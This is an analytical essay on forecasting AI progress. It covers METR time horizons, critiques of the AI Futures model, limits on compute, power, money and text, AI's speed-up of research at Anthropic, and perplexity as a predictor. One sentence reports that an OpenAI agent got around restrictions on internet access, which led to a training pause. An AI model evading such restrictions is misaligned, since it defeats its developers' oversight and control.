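If every doubling took as long as the first, the horizon would double ten times in 45 months and reach 256 hours. The accelerating curve doubles infinitely many times in that time, so its horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even without the speed-up the model adds for AI doing research.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the code and argued that the forecasters had chosen this shape instead of finding it in the data. The date at which the curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so a starting horizon of one nanosecond would lead to infinity on the same day as one of 15 minutes. The forecasters had treated the 10% as certain. Titotal fitted another curve with three adjustable numbers to METR's eleven data points equally well, and that curve gave a horizon of a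 few months in 2030. Across six curves that arguably fitted the record, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30% in that period.

The forecasters replied that this last discrepancy came largely from a bug, and paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes. Fixing the bug moved the date by about nine months. That fix, another critic's corrections and some of the forecasters' own corrections together moved forecaster Eli Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

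They also admitted that their thinking about the accelerating curve had been underdeveloped, but they still defended the curve and said they should have given it more weight. Because METR measures tasks in human time, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than any power law at some point. They didn't see the nanosecond example as a problem, because they thought anyone who assumed a much lower horizon today should also assume a longer doubling time.

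Their reply to the nanosecond example is reasonable. The argument from infinity is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, if one accepts that such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Lifland judged from his own experience with coding projects that the acceleration would become substantial between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. The frontier has only just reached tasks that take a work week, so the record to date can't settle the matter. titotal was therefore right that the data had not determined the curve.

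The disagreement is about the function F that Whitfill and colleagues had to choose. They assume a power law, the AI Futures Project expects F to bend upwards, and the Llama and Qwen models are weak evidence that it bends downwards. But those models had much shorter horizons than the ones at which Lifland expects the upward bend, so F could bend downwards at short horizons and upwards at longer ones.

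### Which assumptions moved the date

The AI Futures Project published a new version, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. It estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to automate all of a company's coding, mainly by extending METR's trend. It then models how AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. Only some of the parameters come from data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

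With Lifland's median parameters, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the accelerating version of the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The group broke down this five-year shift by cause.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
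| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute as an input alongside labour | 1 year |

Most of this delay comes from correcting how the model represented research, and little from new measurements of AI. The old model, for example, implicitly assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find. An error of this kind is easier to find in a causal model than in a general impression of progress, because the model's builders have to specify how each input affects the result. titotal could find the bug because the code was public. The last row adds the input that drives algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' account.

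The remaining uncertainty is large, but we can now see where it lies. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a plain exponential and kept his other settings, his date for the automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. An exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030. According to METR's note, changing only the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate that parameter, so he left it out of his own model.

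Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the companies involved to test influential models of this kind by challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. The AI Futures Project has done some of that comparison itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities forecast in the scenario were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. This is a real test, though the people who made the predictions also graded them.

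The AI Futures Project has kept revising its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for when coding would be automated moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their reliance on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon would be long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI today would work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two.

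In November the group revised its forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Everyone in the group now expects an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given even odds of that happening before 2029. The revision relies heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

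If METR is right, labour was a tighter constraint than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, and the delays they project are probably too long. But the version of their model that includes labour implies that a one-time doubling of the pace would fade unless the supply of AI labour kept growing, because ideas get harder to find. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wished for a reliable study of coding uplift every six months. These studies would show whether the speed-up is still growing, which a single estimate can't.

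## Checking whether the inputs can keep growing

The delay that Whitfill and colleagues projected depends on the assumption that spending on compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Forecasters can check an assumption like that against the supply of chips, electricity and money. They can also check whether the supply of training text, and of people or AI systems to do the research, can keep growing.

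### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines whether training compute can keep growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is 5,000 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024.

Epoch estimated the power for such a run by scaling up Llama's. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw up to 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. Multiplying by 5,000 gives 135 gigawatts. But Epoch expected chips to do four times as much computing per watt by 2030, and a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that. It also expected training runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Dividing by 4 × 2 × 3 leaves about 6 gigawatts. For comparison, an aluminium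 smelter, one of the most energy-intensive kinds of factory, uses up to about 1 gigawatt.

Epoch estimated that by 2030 a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and a network of data centres in different regions could have 2 to 45. It made similar estimates for chips, data and latency. Latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a neural network and between chips, limits how many training steps fit into one run. The dates in the table are based on compute quadrupling every year, starting from Llama's release in July 2024.

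| Constraint | Largest run it allows by 2030 (operations) | Fourfold growth reaches the low end | Fourfold growth reaches the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | mid-2028 | end of 2030 |
| Power across regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | early 2029 | spring 2032 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | late 2029 | 2035 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | early 2030 | early 2033 |
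| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2032 | 2035 |

These are estimates of supply in 2030. Dates before 2030 are therefore too late if anything, since supply may still be growing towards that level, and dates after 2030 leave out any supply added after that year. Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably run short first, then chips.

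Hardware has since grown somewhat more slowly than fourfold a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year). According to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's page of its latest findings, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

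In 2024 the bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Output has still kept rising, and Nvidia is not the only supplier. Broadcom makes AI chips called TPUs with Google. In the third quarter of 2026, it shipped TPUs with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as in the quarter before.

AI's electricity use is probably running ahead of Epoch's forecast. Epoch expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, an estimate it described as arguably conservative. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts AI hardware worldwide at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and chips get 28% more efficient each year, demand for power doubles every year and passes 60 gigawatts in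 mid-2028. If half of that were in the United States, the country would reach 30 gigawatts a year and a half early. But at the same rate, AI would need 477 gigawatts by the middle of 2031, as much as all American power plants produced on average in 2023, so growth will almost certainly slow by then.

Developers who plan three to five years ahead can get more power by building gas or solar plants. Epoch estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Local opposition can still stop a well-funded project. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, but starting again takes time.

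The leading AI companies can also increase their compute faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started with a quarter of it, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it by autumn 2028. Other companies need chips too, so the three would have to slow down sooner. Once their share could rise no further, their compute could grow no faster than the total. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a drop from fourfold to 2.6-fold a year would lengthen a horizon doubling time of 110 days to about 160.

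### Money

Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, so compute took about 60% of it. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's compute spending to an annual rate of about $113 billion by May 2027, while FutureSearch's median forecast for its annualized revenue is $128 billion. That would leave little for salaries, and compute spending would exceed revenue by about the end of that summer.

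Until recently, revenue was rising fast enough to pay for this. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. By autumn, however, Anthropic's revenue was growing about 8% a month, or 2.5-fold a year.

Investors can cover the gap for a while. Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026 in what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also near the limit of what they can fund from income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined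 operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same rate.

This can go on for years if lenders expect to be repaid, but not indefinitely. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $2.6 trillion a year by autumn 2029, more than 2% of current world output. A commenter on the forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects growth to slow around then. They predict 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028 and 5-gigawatt ones between 2029 and 2031, with the larger ones costing at least $50 billion a year. After that, compute for pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from text, would grow not much faster than hardware gets cheaper.

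Whether lenders stay confident depends on AI's customers. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, has a panel of experts assess the field every five years. Constantin quotes its November 2026 report as saying that "AI is not yet paying its way", because AI's effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This is compatible with AI companies' rapid revenue growth, since customers often pay for a technology before they learn to profit from it. But if the profits don't come, customers will have little reason to keep spending more.

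### Text, and the plateau of 2024

How much text a model needs depends on the compute that goes into it. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 fragments of text, or tokens, per weight. At six operations per weight per token, that gives

compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Fourfold growth in compute therefore only requires twice as much text. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens.

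In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By the formula above, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Llama 3.1, it will reach that level in spring 2029. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, will run out of text sooner.

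They can also use the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times in training improves a model almost as much as using new text would. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be enough for the 2030 training run. Epoch estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by then, counting images, audio and video but not the synthetic text that models can write for training.

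In November 2024, several news organisations reported that pretraining was bringing smaller gains. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The following month, he argued that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but the model was expensive, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within months.

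The reports described a real problem, but AI progress did not slow down. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers and so needs checkable problems more than new text. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares reasoning models with other models and finds a one-off jump in performance followed by progress two to three times as fast. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of a speed-up.

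Reasoning models alone don't easily explain the first of those dates, because OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, only in September 2024. Either the estimate of when the index sped up is a few months off, or something else contributed. Even so, a forecaster who read the plateau reports could have asked what else was improving models and found o1-preview, which had come out two months earlier.

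This is only one case, and people remember it because a substitute turned up. By contrast, aircraft designers had no affordable successor to the SR-71. When someone names a limit on an input, it helps to ask whether a substitute already works on a small scale and how far it could grow. In 2024, reasoning training clearly worked on a small scale, but almost nobody outside the AI companies could judge how far it could grow.

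The AI100 panel, twelve experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, has now reached a conclusion much like the one from 2024. According to Constantin, the panel credits scaling with most of the recent advances but thinks that good new data are getting scarce and that training frontier models has become too expensive. It expects further gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The headline about scaling "running out of road" makes it easy to miss that the panel is forecasting a change in method. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it.

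### What the newer gains cost

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that reasoning models improved quickly but thinks the improvement took an unusually large amount of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used charts OpenAI had released with o1, which plot scores on a mathematics competition against two kinds of compute. Letting the model reason longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, using 100 times the compute per answer. On the charts' logarithmic compute scale, the line for reinforcement learning was only half as steep, so the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

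Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction for every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning greatly because they had used so little compute on it. A tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts for this reason that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute. Growth had not slowed by autumn 2026, so the prediction will be right only if it slows by the end of 2027.

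Epoch replies to Ord that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. In 2025 it calculated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions had been falling 40-fold a year. For other tasks and levels of performance, the yearly decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. If a performance gain makes each answer 100 times as expensive at launch, the price returns to its old level in 15 months at a 40-fold yearly decline, and in about two years at a 9-fold decline. But the steepest declines cover only a short period, and cheaper answers have often come from smaller models, which can't shrink forever.

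More recent figures partly support both. Epoch finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so hardware has become better suited to this work. At that rate, the capacity to run agents would grow 100-fold in three years. Epoch also estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, which tends to keep prices up.

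Ord's argument and Epoch's reply mostly apply to different forecasts. For a forecast that some model will reach a 160-hour horizon, the price of running that model matters only if developers can't afford to build or test it. The price matters a lot for a forecast that companies will hand month-long projects to AI, but if it falls rapidly, companies could start doing so within a year or two of a model reaching that horizon. Ord's argument is still the better reason to doubt that developers can repeat the gains of 2024 to 2026 by the same means, because reinforcement learning can grow from a tiny share of compute to a large one only once.

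### AI labour in AI research

AI itself has become one of the inputs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* adds that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. All these numbers come from Anthropic, and nobody has audited them.

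METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides outside evidence. METR's staff examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute. They found that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Their range of 1.3 to 3 for this speedup is a judgment, while the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is statistical and covers only the benchmark index.

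METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If compute accounted for about half of earlier progress, as Whitfill and colleagues' figures suggest, the other half would have to go 2.8 times as fast for total progress to go 1.9 times as fast. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken at face value, that would nearly triple research output if labour's share in producing research were about 0.4, which is between the share Kwa assumes and the share Whitfill and colleagues assume. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but this estimate is at least consistent with the required 2.8-fold speed-up.

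The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

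In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause, that Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did, with little contribution from AI labour. Each company's scores have sped up once. OpenAI's began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. METR agrees that causes other than AI labour probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI labour now accounts for most of the acceleration. OpenAI's programmers also have strong coding agents, yet its progress on the same kind of index has risen only from about 14 to 16 points a year, which favours nostalgebraist's explanation. If that explanation is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate, but if AI labour is the main cause, the rate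 should increase as the models improve.

Outsiders can't check METR's judgment directly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would be "a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to KSL, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, even though a company about to sell shares might want to exaggerate it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the question closely, had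 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Faster progress now doesn't imply that progress will go on getting faster. In a July 2026 note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham ask whether the feedback from AI to research could be strong enough to sustain itself. The equation for algorithmic progress shows what that would take. Suppose research labour is the main input and AI supplies it in proportion to Aˢ, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Then

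growth rate of A ∝ A^(λs − β)

where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The strength of the loop is r = λs/β. Above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, with no other input growing. Below 1, the feedback only amplifies growth that comes from elsewhere, in the long run by a factor of 1/(1 − r).

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. That puts r in this formula between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback would speed up progress by 11 to 25% in the long run. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but he wrote in September, before METR published. If AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, his estimate looks low, unless the gain is a temporary jump from adding a lot of AI labour at once. Even a permanent doubling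 would imply an r of only 0.5, well short of the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in its stock offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such compounding requires r in the formula to be above 1, which a single doubling can't establish.

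METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months. The Indian Express reports that METR is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. For 2027, though, the finding is better evidence than the AI100 panel's more general warning, since METR saw Anthropic's own data.

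### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also decide to slow AI down, and curves fitted to chips or benchmark scores don't account for that. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. The same month, Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Huang and President Trump disagreed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies call on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier".

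So far, none of this has visibly slowed capabilities. METR measured the doubled pace at Anthropic in the weeks around Amodei's appeal. Anthropic had said earlier that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because otherwise it would only change which company leads. A two-week pause is also only about an eighth of a 110-day doubling time.

A pause would have to be long and widely shared to prevent a 160-hour horizon by the end of 2028. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, it will reach 160 hours about 20 months before that deadline, and if it doubles every 220 days, a year before. One model from one company is enough to fulfill the forecast, so every company near the frontier would have to stop for that long. A binding agreement between governments could achieve this, and so could an accident serious enough to make such an agreement possible.

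Companies can also keep training models without releasing them. When METR published, Anthropic had not released the models from three training runs it finished between July and October 2026. If this becomes common, published scores will lag behind the companies' internal models, and a forecast that depends on METR publishing a figure could fail even though the capability exists.

The table gives the nearest limit on each input. The dates assume that present growth rates hold until then.

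| Input | Latest growth | Nearest limit | When it would bind | Substitutes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Compute spending up 4-fold a year at Anthropic, 3-fold at OpenAI | Revenue, then investors' willingness to cover the gap | From 2027 | Stock offerings, borrowing |
| Chips | World capacity up 2.6-fold a year | Leading companies' share of world supply | By autumn 2028 | More suppliers, more efficient chips |
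| Power | Roughly doubling every year | Campus size and permits, then national supply | 2028 for one campus, about 2031 for supply | Linked sites, new gas and solar plants |
| Public text | Need doubles when compute quadruples | About 300 trillion tokens | About 2029, earlier for small models | Repeated text, synthetic data, reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | Until recently faster than total compute | Its share of training compute | 2026 or 2027 | Cheaper ways to run models |
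| AI research labour | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast as before | Ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute | Unknown, METR saw no limit before late 2027 | More capable research agents |
| Freedom to continue | Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 | A decision by companies or governments | Any time | Training without release |

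## From a rising score to a named capability

Even if none of these limits binds before 2030 and every score keeps rising at its present rate, a forecaster couldn't say when AI will complete month-long software projects unaided. The trend shows when AI will reach each score, but not which score corresponds to that capability. People often skip the step of identifying that score. *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, by the commentator Hanania, quotes a critic who points to exponential growth on METR's chart, the ECI and a third benchmark, and concludes that such trends suggest "very short timelines". To support that conclusion, the critic would need to specify the score at which the capability would have arrived.

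Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares raise this objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But they argue that nobody knows what a system will be able to do when the line reaches a given height. For example, someone can project a model's future perplexity, but has to run the model to find out how well it plays chess.

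### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The prediction error in scaling laws is log-perplexity, so perplexity is e raised to the power of that error. A model that always assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of four tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4.

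In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that the models had not trained on. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, links some of these values to capabilities. The middle column below is e^(−log-perplexity), the probability that a model typically gives to the right token. This assumes OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

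| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a 2026 model) | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | about 50% | Unknown |

A rise from 40% to 47% gives no sign that a model will start solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki agrees that it was "not at all clear a priori" which capabilities would appear at which values. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the axis.

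The date is only slightly easier to estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, but almost three years at the old one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

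Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 hardly differs from GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. Over the same period, the time horizon of the best models rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to the METR figures Lee gives. Nearly all of that progress is invisible in perplexity, because letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity.

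Some of the flat stretch may also come from how perplexity was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. If the new method uses 5% fewer tokens for the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a log-perplexity of 0.96 instead of 0.91, because each token contains more to predict. Toby Ord suspects that the whole graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text.

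A future bend in the curve would be just as hard to interpret. Log-perplexity can't fall below the floor in the scaling law, so progress on it has to slow near that floor, and OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. OpenAI expects small improvements there to bring larger gains in capability than improvements of the same size did earlier.

### Predictable error, unpredictable skills

Developers can predict the error itself well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's final error on internal code. It also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But on one reasoning test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

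Such surprises led to a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from scoring methods that made steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 3%, one that does so 80% of the time scores 33%, and one that does so 95% of the time scores 77%.

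This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because clients also judge work as a whole. If a software project takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets 99% of steps right completes 13% of projects, and one that gets 99.9% right completes 82%. Agents can fix some of their mistakes, so they should do better. To predict when they will complete such projects, a forecaster needs to know how many critical steps a project has and how many mistakes agents fix, and nobody has good figures for either.

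In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho checked how often performance on a single task can be forecast from prediction error. They re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found predictable improvement on 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also change the trend. The models were small, and larger ones might improve steadily on some of the tasks that showed no trend, but a forecaster would need to know beforehand which tasks.

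Samir Gadre and colleagues, who trained those models, had found in 2024 that prediction error did predict the *average* score over many tasks. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual tasks, which helps explain why the ECI rises so steadily. It also means a smooth index can hide very uneven progress on the capability someone cares about.

Newer work is more encouraging. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a simple power law in training compute describes accuracy on several popular benchmarks well, if the ratio of training data to model size stays fixed. But these benchmarks are standard question sets on which models of the size they studied already make progress. There is no similar record of partial success on month-long projects to extrapolate from.

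### The time horizon as a bridge to real work

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so it could solve the problem if METR's tasks represent jobs well. Readers naturally take 160 hours to mean a month on the job, whether or not the tasks support that reading.

In 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the time people need for a task is a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ enormously in difficulty for a machine. A year later, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus called 50% success "a low bar" and complained that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. He also thinks the methods behind the recent gains work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result.

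Nathan Witkin, another critic, has criticized the human times themselves. METR found many of its human testers through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, which could have encouraged slow work. But it also offered bonuses for speed and success, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. A more serious problem is that the testers were usually new to the code they worked on. In METR's original 2025 study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems.

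The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from 1 to 4 hours. In the public collection that METR drew on, most tasks of about that length are security puzzles and machine-learning engineering, which developers deliberately train their models to do. Developers could therefore raise their models' measured time horizon faster than the models' general ability without cheating. METR has since enlarged the suite, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

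METR has tested some of these limits. The 2025 study rated each task for messiness, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. That August, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the code that METR's reviewers examined was ready to use as it stood, because documentation, tests or code quality fell short. The model is now old, but the experiment still shows that code can do much better on automatic tests than in an engineer's review.

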